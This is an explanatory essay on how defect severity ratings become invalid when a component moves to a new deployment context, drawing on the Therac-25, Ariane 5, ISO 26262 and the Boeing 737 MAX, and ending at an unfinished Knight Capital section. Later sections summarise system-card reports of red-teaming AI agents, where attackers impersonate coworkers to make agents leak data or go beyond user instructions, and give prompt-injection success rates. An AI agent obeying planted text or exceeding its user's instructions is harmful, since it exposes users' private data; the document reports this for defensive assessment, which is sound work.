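# When a defect judged harmless in one deployment context becomes dangerous in another

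## What a severity rating measures and why it depends on the setting

Developers of complex products rarely fix every defect they find. They record some and leave them in place because the harm looks small, rare or easy to catch. A defect or weakness accepted in this way is a known limitation. It usually carries a severity rating, a class such as "low" or "critical" that helps to decide how much attention it gets. The rating holds for a particular deployment context, meaning the inputs, users, connected systems, permissions and safeguards around the component in use. When someone reuses the component elsewhere, joins it to other parts or lets it act with less supervision, the rating can become wrong even though the defect hasn't changed. Engineers met this problem in rockets, aircraft, medical machines and cars before it appeared in systems built on language models.

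### The same fault in two radiation machines

A well-documented example comes from radiation therapy. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-20 treatment machine with a French company, CGR, and later built the Therac-25 on its own. Both machines could treat patients with X-rays or electrons, and AECL's engineers reused Therac-20 software routines for the Therac-25's electron mode. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 massively overdosed six people. Two of the overdoses happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes the software fault behind those two overdoses.

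The operator at Tyler typed "x" for X-ray, noticed that the prescription called for electrons, moved the cursor up and changed the letter. One part of the program set the beam's operating parameters while another moved the turntable that puts the right equipment in the beam's path. If the correction came after the program had marked data entry as complete, the beam kept its X-ray parameters while the turntable moved to the electron position, and the software did not check for the mismatch. X-ray mode uses a beam current about 100 times greater than electron mode because a filter on the turntable absorbs much of the beam. With the turntable in the electron position, the filter was out of the beam's path. Both patients died, and later simulations put the first patient's dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against a prescribed 180.

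A Therac-20 at the University of Chicago had blown fuses for as long as the centre had owned it, sometimes three times a week when a new class of students started on the machine, and then not for months. After hearing about the Therac-25 accidents in Tyler, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, experimented and found that certain editing sequences were associated with the blown fuses. The same bug was the cause. On the Therac-20 it was "just a nuisance", in Leveson and Turner's words, because independent hardware circuits monitored the beam and prevented it from turning on. AECL had decided not to duplicate all of that hardware in the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

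The case is an imperfect example of a stale rating because nobody had rated the fault. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that the Therac-20 problems went unrecognised until after the Therac-25 accidents because the hardware contained their effects. AECL had found a "cursor up" problem at two clinics in 1985 and thought it had fixed it, but there is no way to tell whether that problem was related. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded residual software errors and gave "computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 in a billion without justifying the figure. Still, if someone at Chicago had traced the blown fuses to the bug earlier and filed it as a nuisance, the entry would have been correct for the Therac-20 but badly wrong if copied into the Therac-25's records. Leveson and Turner concluded that "safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used."

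### Severity, exposure and controllability

Three separate factors made the difference between a blown fuse and a death. The car industry names them in ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road-safety regulator, sets out the standard's definitions and applies them.

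Severity is how bad the harm is if the defect takes effect in a given setting. ISO 26262's classes run from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure is how often the system is in situations where the defect matters, from E0 ("incredible") to E4 (high probability). Controllability is how likely a person or another safeguard is to prevent the harm in time, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable), so a higher number means less control. ISO 26262 defines controllability in terms of people's timely reactions, possibly with outside support, but for machines in general it makes sense to count automatic safeguards such as the Therac-20's circuits as well.

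Under this scheme, the two Theracs differed mostly in controllability. The potential severity was presumably similar, since an uncontrolled beam is dangerous whichever machine produces it. Exposure varied with the operators. Chicago's students triggered the fault through inventive editing, and the Tyler operator triggered it because long practice had made her fast. The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first serious accident.

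The Therac-25 had nothing that could stop the harm. The operator sat outside a shielded room, and on the day of the first accident neither the video nor the audio link was working. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's documentation did not explain, and a dose reading of 6 units when she had asked for 202. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did after a pause.

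In practice, severity ratings often combine these factors. The usual scale in computer security is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), says that CVSS measures severity and "is not a measure of risk". Yet its base score, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains, combines the impact of an attack with how easy it is to carry out, including whether a user has to do something first. Ease of attack overlaps a good deal with controllability. The database publishes only base scores, without the metrics that would adjust a score to a particular organisation's systems.

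Severity ratings have carried over to AI. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the severity of failures in autonomous language-model systems by the scope of harm, its reversibility, the system's autonomy, and the chance of detecting the failure before it causes harm. The paper presents these ratings as illustrative. When a failure's consequences depend heavily on context, its rating is for a typical high-stakes scenario.

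A score that mixes harm, likelihood and safeguards may be good enough for deciding what to fix next. It works poorly when the setting changes, because a reader can't tell from "low" alone whether the defect was harmless, rare, or dangerous but well guarded.

### How ISO 26262 turns the three factors into a class

ISO 26262 rates the factors separately and then explicitly combines them into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary part of the standard, defines an ASIL as one of four levels that specify which requirements and safety measures a developer must apply to avoid unreasonable risk. The levels range from A, the least stringent, to D, the most stringent. Below A is QM, for "quality management", which is not an ASIL and requires only ordinary good engineering practice.

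| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, reproduces the table by adding the three class numbers. A sum of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Any lower sum is QM, and so is any combination in which one factor is zero. The sum is only a memory aid because the classes are ordered steps, so E4 does not mean twice as much exposure as E2.

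In one of the scenes that Becker and colleagues rated, a car leaves its lane because the lane-centring system steers too little. The car is doing 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway. The system handles steering and speed, and the driver is supposed to supervise it but is not paying attention. Severity is S3 because the car would hit a solid object off the road. Exposure is E4 because cars spend more than 10% of their operating time in such conditions. Controllability is C3 because an inattentive driver can do little in time. The ratings add up to 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which corresponds to class D.

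The same hazard was rated class B in a car designed to keep the driver engaged. Because B is the worst result across all the driving situations the analysts considered, the highway scene's controllability can have been no worse than C1 if the scene kept its S3 and E4 ratings. The class differs by two levels depending on whether the driver is watching the road, even though the steering system's fault is the same.

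Of the 36 combinations in the table, 18 are rated QM, and eight of those have a sum of exactly 6, so a one-level increase in one factor makes them ASIL A. The final class alone does not show how severe a hazard is. S3 with E1 and C2 is QM, for example, even though the hazard can be fatal. Becker and colleagues point out that a low class in such a case reflects low exposure or good controllability and does not make the hazard any less severe.

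An ASIL also applies to a hazardous event, meaning a malfunction in a particular operating situation. Schildbach describes how requirements and components then inherit the highest class of the safety goals they serve, so a component's ASIL comes from an analysis of the whole vehicle. None of the three factors measures how often the defect appears. Exposure measures how often the vehicle is in the operating situation, whether or not anything fails.

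ISO 26262 is also limited to malfunctions, but a machine-learning perception system can work exactly as designed and still misread the road. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) examined a hands-off driving feature that might switch itself on in unsuitable conditions. Under ISO 26262 the hazard was rated QM, partly because the driver remains responsible, even though its severity was S2 and its controllability C2. They argue that ISO 21448, the related standard for hazards without malfunctions, calls for further assessment. In the table above, S2 with C2 is QM only if exposure is E2 or lower.

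### Three ways a rating goes stale

Other documents besides the defect list rely on severity ratings. One is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. If a safety case assumes that a known limitation is minor, a change of context can make that assumption false even if nobody has changed the text.

Reuse in a new setting can change all three factors. Exposure is perhaps the easiest to overlook, because new users and surroundings bring different inputs. A driver-assistance system that misses a truck crossing its path, as one did in a fatal Florida crash in 2016, is more dangerous on roads with cross traffic. Severity depends on what the component is used for. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes stricter treatment for AI systems in aviation, biological design or control of critical infrastructure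 than for general-purpose systems of equal capability, on the grounds that the worst case differs. Controllability changed in the Therac-25, when AECL reused the routines without all the hardware that had contained their errors.

**Combination with other parts** often affects controllability, because one part's rating may depend on another part working. Becker and colleagues give the example of a car that swerves unintentionally. The hazard may get a lower ASIL when analyzed as part of the brake system, because the analyst assumes that the driver can still steer. It may get a higher one when analyzed as part of the steering system, because the driver may be unable to steer, though the analyst still assumes that the brakes work. Each rating is reasonable under its own assumption, but a fault that disabled steering and brakes together would make both assumptions false. Combination can also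 raise exposure if one part keeps producing inputs that another handles badly, and raise severity if the output now feeds something more dangerous.

More autonomy mainly worsens controllability, because it removes the person who would have caught the error. Of the five lane-centring hazards that Becker and colleagues rated, four went from B with an engaged driver to D without one. The fifth, steering too much, was D, the highest class, in every case, so more autonomy could not raise it.

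A language model gains autonomy when it is made into an agent, a system that takes actions through tools over many steps. OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, notes that agentic AI has no standard definition. Its own working definition adds that such systems define and pursue goals and draw on memory. Making up facts is an old weakness of language models, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes how, in an agent, a made-up fact becomes an incorrect tool call and then influences later steps. Prompt injection, in which the model mistakes text planted in a document for an instruction, also matters more once the model can act on that text.

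*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that run computer networks, states as a design rule that autonomy raises failure severity. When an agent that only advises fails, it mostly wastes time or misleads, whereas one that executes changes can damage the network. The rule, which the paper calls qualitative, combines two factors: removing a human checkpoint, which worsens controllability, and granting permission to make changes, which raises severity. The two often occur together, but an agent that can only read data can run unattended for hours without gaining any new power to do damage directly.

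*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy drawn from a collection of incidents, suggests that the underlying weakness often stays the same as an agent's autonomy increases. Every type of failure in the taxonomy occurred at both lower and higher autonomy, and greater autonomy changed how a failure appeared more often than it changed the category. A more autonomous agent could carry an error into external actions before the user had reviewed the steps.

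A defect can become more dangerous in a new setting even if its rate stays the same. As an invented example, a model that makes up a fact in 1 of every 100 answers produces 100 errors in 10,000 answers. If people read each answer before using it and catch 95% of the errors, 5 get through, perhaps as wrong sentences in a draft. If an agent acts on each answer unread, all 100 get through, and some may be payments or deleted files. Testing the model alone would give the same error rate in both settings. Long tasks also increase exposure. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

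The Therac-25's software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and Leveson writes that the manufacturer, AECL, assumed the software was safe because it was reliable.

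## Writing down the conditions a rating depends on

Nobody had rated the fault in the Therac-25, but the engineers behind the Ariane 5 rocket had found the weakness that destroyed its first flight, analysed it and decided to accept it. The weakness was harmless on the older Ariane 4 but dangerous on Ariane 5. No reviewer noticed this because the reason for accepting it was hard to find in the project's documents.

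### Ariane 5 Flight 501

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded at an altitude of roughly 4 km. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a single number inside the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The on-board computer uses this data to steer the nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems, one active and one on standby, and their design, particularly the software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

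Before launch, part of that software aligns the unit by working out which way is down and which way is north. One value it calculates, called horizontal bias, depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses. The program converts this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767, so a larger value causes an error.

The engineers knew that conversions could fail in this way. They checked every operation that might cause such an error and found seven variables at risk. But the project had set a maximum workload target of 80% for the unit's processor, so they protected four of the variables and left three unprotected, including horizontal bias. They reasoned that the three either were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to this.

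The conclusion was correct for Ariane 4. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that on Ariane 4's trajectory, horizontal bias could not reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of flight, with an adequate margin. But the analysis behind the conclusion seems to have been limited. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to examine the unprotected variables, and nobody had fully understood what values horizontal bias might take if the alignment function kept running after lift-off.

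Alignment makes sense only while the rocket stands still at a known position, so the alignment function served no purpose in flight, but it kept running. On earlier Arianes, it ran for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, instead of repeating an alignment that takes 45 minutes or more. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and didn't need the feature, but the developers kept it so that the rocket would share software with Ariane 4. The Board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

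Ariane 5 accelerates harder at first than Ariane 4, and its horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast. About 30 seconds after lift-off, some ten seconds before the alignment function would have stopped, horizontal bias exceeded the limit. The standby unit failed first, and the active unit, which ran identical software, failed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any error. That is a reasonable response to a random hardware fault, because a working spare can take over, but here the standby unit had already failed. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the on-board computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

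### The missing line in the specification

The engineers had two good opportunities to catch the problem in testing. They tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 needed, but never with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The partners had agreed to leave the trajectory data out of the unit's requirements. The simulations of the complete flight used software models instead of the real units. The original plan had included the real units, but the project team dropped them in 1992, partly on the grounds that they were already fully qualified.

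One recorded condition would have been enough to expose the mismatch: "Horizontal bias must stay below 32,768 while alignment runs. Shown only for Ariane 4's trajectory." Anyone with Ariane 5's planned trajectory could then have checked by calculation or simulation whether the rocket would stay within that limit. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board took much the same view. It found that the unit's specification listed no operational restrictions arising from how it was built. The Board wrote that declaring such restrictions "should be mandatory for every mission-critical device" and would have revealed that Ariane 5's trajectory did not comply.

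A written condition still has to reach someone who can check it. The unit's supplier worked from requirements that did not include the new trajectory, and the people who had the trajectory had little reason to read the unit's source code. The European Space Agency's response, described in *Ariane 501* (1996), included having equipment makers report how their equipment behaves both normally and when it fails, and having the system's designers tell the makers how the rocket would use it.

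### A record for each rating

A useful record of a rating lists the defect, the harm considered, the range of inputs, the connected systems, the permissions, the safeguards relied on and the event that makes the rating expire. Here is an invented entry for the Ariane weakness, based on the Board's later findings. It assumes that Ariane 4's other systems handled the unit's data as Ariane 5's did.

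| Field | Entry for Ariane 4 | Same field on Ariane 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | Unprotected conversion of horizontal bias; a value above 32,767 shuts down the processor | Unchanged |
| Harm considered | Loss of guidance, then loss of the rocket | Unchanged |
| Input range | Horizontal velocities on Ariane 4's trajectory, first 40 seconds of flight | Velocity builds up five times as fast |
| Connected systems | On-board computer, nozzles | Unchanged |
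| Permissions | The computer moves the nozzles on this unit's data, with no human in between | Unchanged |
| Safeguards relied on | The margin below the limit. The standby unit doesn't count, because it runs the same software | No margin |
| Rating | Severity very high, exposure negligible, controllability very poor | Exposure near certain |
| Expires when | The launcher, the trajectory or the alignment period changes | Expired |

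Because each factor has its own entry, readers can see that the Ariane 4 rating depended entirely on exposure. If the value had exceeded the limit, nothing would have reduced the harm.

The safeguards line is more useful if it names the kind of failure each safeguard covers. "Two redundant units" should protect against a random hardware fault, but may not protect against other kinds of failure. The expiry line works best when it names an event rather than a date, at least in a case like this one, because a yearly review would have done little for Ariane 4, where the rating stayed valid, and might have come too late for Ariane 5. A blank field should mean that nobody has checked, not that any value is acceptable.

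Engineers already have too many documents to read. Ariane's reviewers handled thousands of problems and potential failures, and the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board said the volume of documentation had obscured the crucial assumption. More forms could make this worse, which is a reason to keep records short, store them with the component and maintain them properly. The Board recommended giving justification documents the same attention as code, and asked for outside reviewers who would examine the substance of an argument instead of just confirming that someone had done a check.

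### Assumptions of use and safety contracts

The car industry has a formal way of passing such conditions from the supplier, who makes a component, to the integrator, who builds it into a system. The supplier often doesn't know which vehicle the component will go into. In ISO 26262, a component developed for reuse without that knowledge is a "safety element out of context". The supplier imagines a plausible vehicle, including the parts around the component and the safety requirements the component will have to meet. From this, the supplier derives assumptions of use, which are the conditions the surrounding system must meet for the component's safety claims to hold. The integrator then has to establish that the real vehicle meets them.

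The standard tells engineers to consider, assume and validate the information but offers little help with how to do so, according to *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues. The paper proposes writing the assumptions as safety contracts, each of which pairs an assumption about the component's surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour.

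In a strong contract ⟨A, G⟩, assumption A must hold in every system that uses the component, and the component then guarantees G. A weak contract ⟨B, H⟩ adds guarantee H only where B and all the strong assumptions hold. An integrator who doesn't need H can ignore B.

Šljivo and colleagues analyse a software component that moves the lifting arm of a wheel loader to a preset position. One strong contract requires the integrator to set a speed limit of no more than 20 km/h, and guarantees that the component switches itself off whenever the loader exceeds that limit. A weak contract guarantees that the arm will stop within 0.04 radians of its target if the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians, the arm's mechanism deviates by no more than 0.01 and the stored position adds no error. The remaining 0.01 is the component's own inaccuracy.

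The supplier assumed that stopping accuracy would need ASIL B. The component then went into two machines from the same product line. One, a giant loader, works on closed construction sites on jobs that need little precision. A wrong movement command isn't hazardous there, so the accuracy requirement dropped to QM. The other is a small loader whose arm rises twice as fast. It often works outside construction sites, for example in public services, and its jobs usually need precision. The same error is safety-critical there, and the small loader has a better angle sensor and an error-detecting code for the stored position so that the weak contract holds. If someone had copied the giant loader's defect list to the small one, an error that can endanger bystanders would have been rated QM.

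An integrator who receives a component with contracts has four main things to check:

1. Do the safety requirements that the supplier assumed match those of the real system, including their ASILs?
2. Does every strong assumption hold? If not, the integrator has to adapt the system, modify the component or choose another one.
3. Which weak guarantees do the system's requirements depend on, and do their assumptions hold?
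4. Is the supplier's evidence strict enough for the ASIL, and did the tests cover the conditions that the component will now meet?

A later change to the component or the system requires reassessing all of the component's contracts. Some of the work is manual, because people have to match the assumed requirements to the real ones and judge by inspection whether a set of contracts is sufficient. The method also needs contracts for the rest of the system, not just the reused part. Šljivo and colleagues demonstrated it on two related machines, which shows how it works but gives little evidence of how many mistakes it would catch in practice.

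Its main weakness is that it can miss an assumption nobody wrote down. In a longer version of the work, Šljivo and colleagues describe two components with related contracts about timing. One contract includes the compiler settings that its guarantee depends on, and the other leaves them out. Comparing the two can reveal the omission. If both contracts left out the settings, though, the comparison would show no difference and the check would pass.

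Comparing the specification of Ariane 5's inertial reference unit with its requirements would probably not have revealed a conflict, because the specification contained no limit on horizontal velocity and the requirements didn't include the Ariane 5 trajectory. The best protection against an unwritten assumption is to run the real component on the new setting's inputs. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated accelerometer signals and a turntable would have exposed the failure. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software on a computer with the flight's actual trajectory and reproduced the chain of events that led to the failure.

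### Limitations in AI model and system cards

AI developers publish documents that play a similar role to a component's specification. A model card is usually a short description of a model, its intended uses and its limitations. A system card tends to be longer and to cover safety tests and safeguards as well. For a company that builds a product on someone else's model, these cards are often the main public source on what could go wrong. (A full safety case for the model as a component would go much further.)

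Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) is the card for a model that helps robots understand their surroundings and tell whether they have completed a task. Its "Known Limitations" section is one sentence referring the reader to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model that the robotics model is based on. The same section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) refers the reader to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) refers the reader to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. The limitations themselves are in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro may have some of the general limitations of such models, such as hallucinations (made-up facts), it may occasionally be slow or time out, and its knowledge ends in January 2025.

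Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, lists the Gemini 3 Pro card as last updated on 18 November 2025, more than eight months before the robotics card. The limitations text has stayed the same since then, although the intended uses have changed. Google DeepMind recommends Gemini 3.5 Flash for "multi-week enterprise processes", and the robotics model is for machines that move. It isn't clear that all of the limitations text applies to the newer models, since it explicitly gives Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cutoff.

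How serious the timeouts in that line are depends on the setting. In a chat window, a timeout is a minor annoyance. A robot, however, might be waiting for the model to confirm that it has a firm grip on something, and the danger then depends on what the robot does while it waits. An integrator would want an entry like this one (the figures are invented): "About 1 in 500 calls takes longer than 10 seconds. This is harmless if the robot holds still until the reply arrives. It needs a new rating if the robot moves while waiting or works near people." The actual text doesn't include a rate, a harm, a safeguard or the conditions under which the rating would stop applying.

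The Google DeepMind card for the robotics model does state one important condition, that users must not use the model for safety-critical work, for example in healthcare, transportation or other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death, injury or property damage. This is a strong assumption about use, and it rules out many of the worst harms if everyone obeys it. An integrator still has to decide whether, say, a warehouse counts as safety-critical. The card also points to a release post and a technical report for safety evaluations, so Google DeepMind has published more on the subject than the limitations section.

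OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has an entry that comes much closer to a rating record. On 29 September 2026, 26 days after publishing the card, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A dot works through connected apps such as email and picks up new content without waiting for a request. OpenAI therefore had people attack it again, for example by impersonating coworkers or marketplace websites, to make it disclose sensitive data or go beyond the user's instructions. OpenAI then changed the policy on when a dot must ask the user for confirmation and retested selected scenarios.

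OpenAI said it accepted some remaining known vulnerabilities because attacks were often hard to reproduce and typically needed significant setup, along with either very permissive user prompts or advanced techniques across several surfaces. So the entry covers the harm, the connected systems (email, calendar, shopping and business tools), one safeguard and the circumstances in which the weakness matters.

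The passage on human testing does not describe the remaining vulnerabilities or give a success rate for the attacks. There may be a good reason, as OpenAI keeps details that could help attackers in an internal report. The passage also gives no expiry condition beyond a general promise to keep testing, which is harder to explain. One of the stated circumstances, permissive prompts, depends entirely on users. If people get tired of confirmation requests and start telling their dots not to ask, exposure could rise without any change to the model. OpenAI tested dots instructed never to ask permission and found that the new policy mitigated the problems in those scenarios. But the passage gives no figure for how common such prompts are, so a reader can't tell when the original judgement would stop being valid.

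Some of these fields can hold numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that any agent with permission both to read private data and to act for the user is exposed to prompt injection through planted text. It also reports results with and without a set of probes that inspect what an agent's tools return before the model acts on it. In one test, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Without the probes, 9.26% of the attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the scenarios. With the probes, 2.05% of the attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 18 scenarios. Anthropic notes that the setup favours the attacker, who in real life would know less about the target and have fewer tries. Still, an integrator who plans to run the model without the probes can see that about four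 and a half times as many attempts succeeded without them in this test.

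## Deciding which changes reopen a rating

A record of the conditions behind a rating helps only if someone checks it when those conditions change. Reviewing the rating takes time and can lead to a redesign or extra training, so people under pressure have reasons to decide that a change is too small to matter. On the Boeing 737 MAX, engineers let an automatic function move a control surface about four times as far as before and act at lower speeds, but kept its existing hazard classes. The function contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

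### How MCAS grew

The 737 MAX is a version of the older 737 Next Generation with larger engines, which tended to pitch the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

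MCAS originally worked only at high speed, in conditions airliners rarely meet. It activated only with both a certain g-force and a high angle of attack, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at those speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

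*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) describes the version of MCAS that airlines received. It pushed the nose down when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted and a single sensor showed a high angle of attack. If the pilot reversed this with the trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. On both accident flights the left sensor read far higher than the right one, by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

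On earlier 737s, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor could set off the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the pilot's controls. On the MAX, the same fault could also cause MCAS, an automatic flight control function, to move the stabilizer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from ten aviation authorities and NASA, concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that MCAS invalidated some of Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond. Boeing had carried those assumptions over from earlier aircraft without formally validating them.

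### The classes before and after

Aviation engineers class a failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it, taking the crew's expected response into account. Controllability is therefore already part of the class. Each class then limits how often the failure may happen. These are the usual limits for large aircraft:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
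|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Less control or redundancy, or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, perhaps serious injuries or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation as major in the normal flight envelope, which covers the speeds and manoeuvres of ordinary flying. It classed the same failure as hazardous in the wider operational envelope, which includes steep turns and other unusual manoeuvres. Boeing kept both classes after it redesigned MCAS.

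Boeing told the NTSB in 2019 that the major classification rested on three expectations about pilots. Pilots would notice the stabilizer moving because the trim wheel turned, the flight path changed or the controls grew heavier. They could return to level flight by pulling on the control column or trimming. If the stabilizer kept moving, they would recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it.

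The hazardous class also depended on exposure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had multiplied the probability of the failure by 1 in 1,000, its figure for the chance that the aircraft would be in the operational envelope. With that factor, a failure could occur once in 10,000 flight hours and still meet the limit of 1 in 10 million. The panel said this was not standard industry practice and that the factor existed to help engineers choose flight tests, not to lower a failure probability.

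A major hazard did not require redundant sensors, so Boeing connected MCAS to one sensor at a time. Boeing counted 25 stick-shaker activations, mostly from angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s. This rate, about 1 in 10 million hours, was well within the limit for a major hazard. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the sensor's good record would not have been enough, because US guidance says that no single failure should have a catastrophic result.

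### Why Boeing kept its rating

The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator after the March 2016 change and left its classification unchanged. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C of its requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the aircraft entered service with Revision E. Both accounts can be true if Boeing repeated a simulator test but never included the change in its formal analysis.

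Boeing did not update the formal analysis because it considered high speed the critical case. This makes some physical sense because aerodynamic force grows roughly with the square of speed, so at half the speed a stabilizer must move about four times as far to have the same effect. The increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees is close to fourfold. The argument may hold for a single activation in the manoeuvre MCAS was designed for, but it doesn't cover a sensor that repeatedly triggers MCAS in ordinary flight.

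The pilot's reaction time also became more important. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds, taking one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move 1.08 degrees in that time, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. At that rate, a function limited to 0.6 degrees stops after about 2.2 seconds, before the pilot is expected to respond, but one limited to 2.5 degrees runs for about 9.3 seconds. Raising the limit therefore left the pilot to stop a movement that the software would previously have cut short. The first activations on the two accident flights lasted 10 and 9 seconds.

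The panel found no studies to support the official guidance behind the four-second figure. It also noted that test pilots, unlike airline pilots, know which failure is coming. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to react to a runaway stabilizer and found the result catastrophic. An engineer then asked colleagues whether they should "step up to catastrophic", on the assumption that some pilots would be too slow. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 repeated the test result. The test took place during a steep turn, so it didn't reproduce the later accidents, but it did show that the hazard class depended heavily on reaction time.

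Boeing's tests were also too simple. Its engineers made the stabilizer move without simulating the sensor failure that could cause this, so the test pilots did not also have to deal with the stick shaker or the airspeed and altitude warnings. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests covered movement up to the maximum MCAS could command, though accounts differ on whether they reached the new limit of 2.5 degrees.

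Finally, Boeing treated several unwanted activations as no worse than one, because it expected the crew to restore the trim each time. In June 2016, a test pilot found MCAS counteracting his attempts to trim the aircraft. One engineer wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up "in a large mistrim", but did not think this was a safety issue. Those at a meeting two days later decided that no redesign was needed to deal with false sensor readings. In simulator tests after the Lion Air crash, two activations that the pilot had not countered made the control column too heavy to move.

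### What the regulator was told

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017. Boeing says it repeatedly told the FAA that it had extended MCAS to low speeds, and that FAA staff saw the expanded version during certification flights. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that some communications mentioned the new range, but found that they did not emphasise MCAS. The committee found no sign that Boeing had passed on the 10-second test result, and Boeing found no record of sharing the documents that contained it.

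Boeing's paperwork was worse than its briefings. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing did not update its certification plans to describe MCAS's low-speed function, and the documents it submitted would not have made FAA engineers aware of the limits on MCAS's authority. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash, quoted in *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019), found that the stabilizer could move much further than the original safety assessment specified. The FAA had also delegated approval of the main safety analysis to Boeing employees who worked on the agency's behalf.

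On the morning the two managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS look familiar. At a meeting in 2013, employees planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Any rule for reopening ratings has to account for this incentive. If a rating is reopened only when a change counts as new, people who would have to do extra work can usually find a way to describe the change as part of something that already exists.

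### Dormant code at Knight Capital

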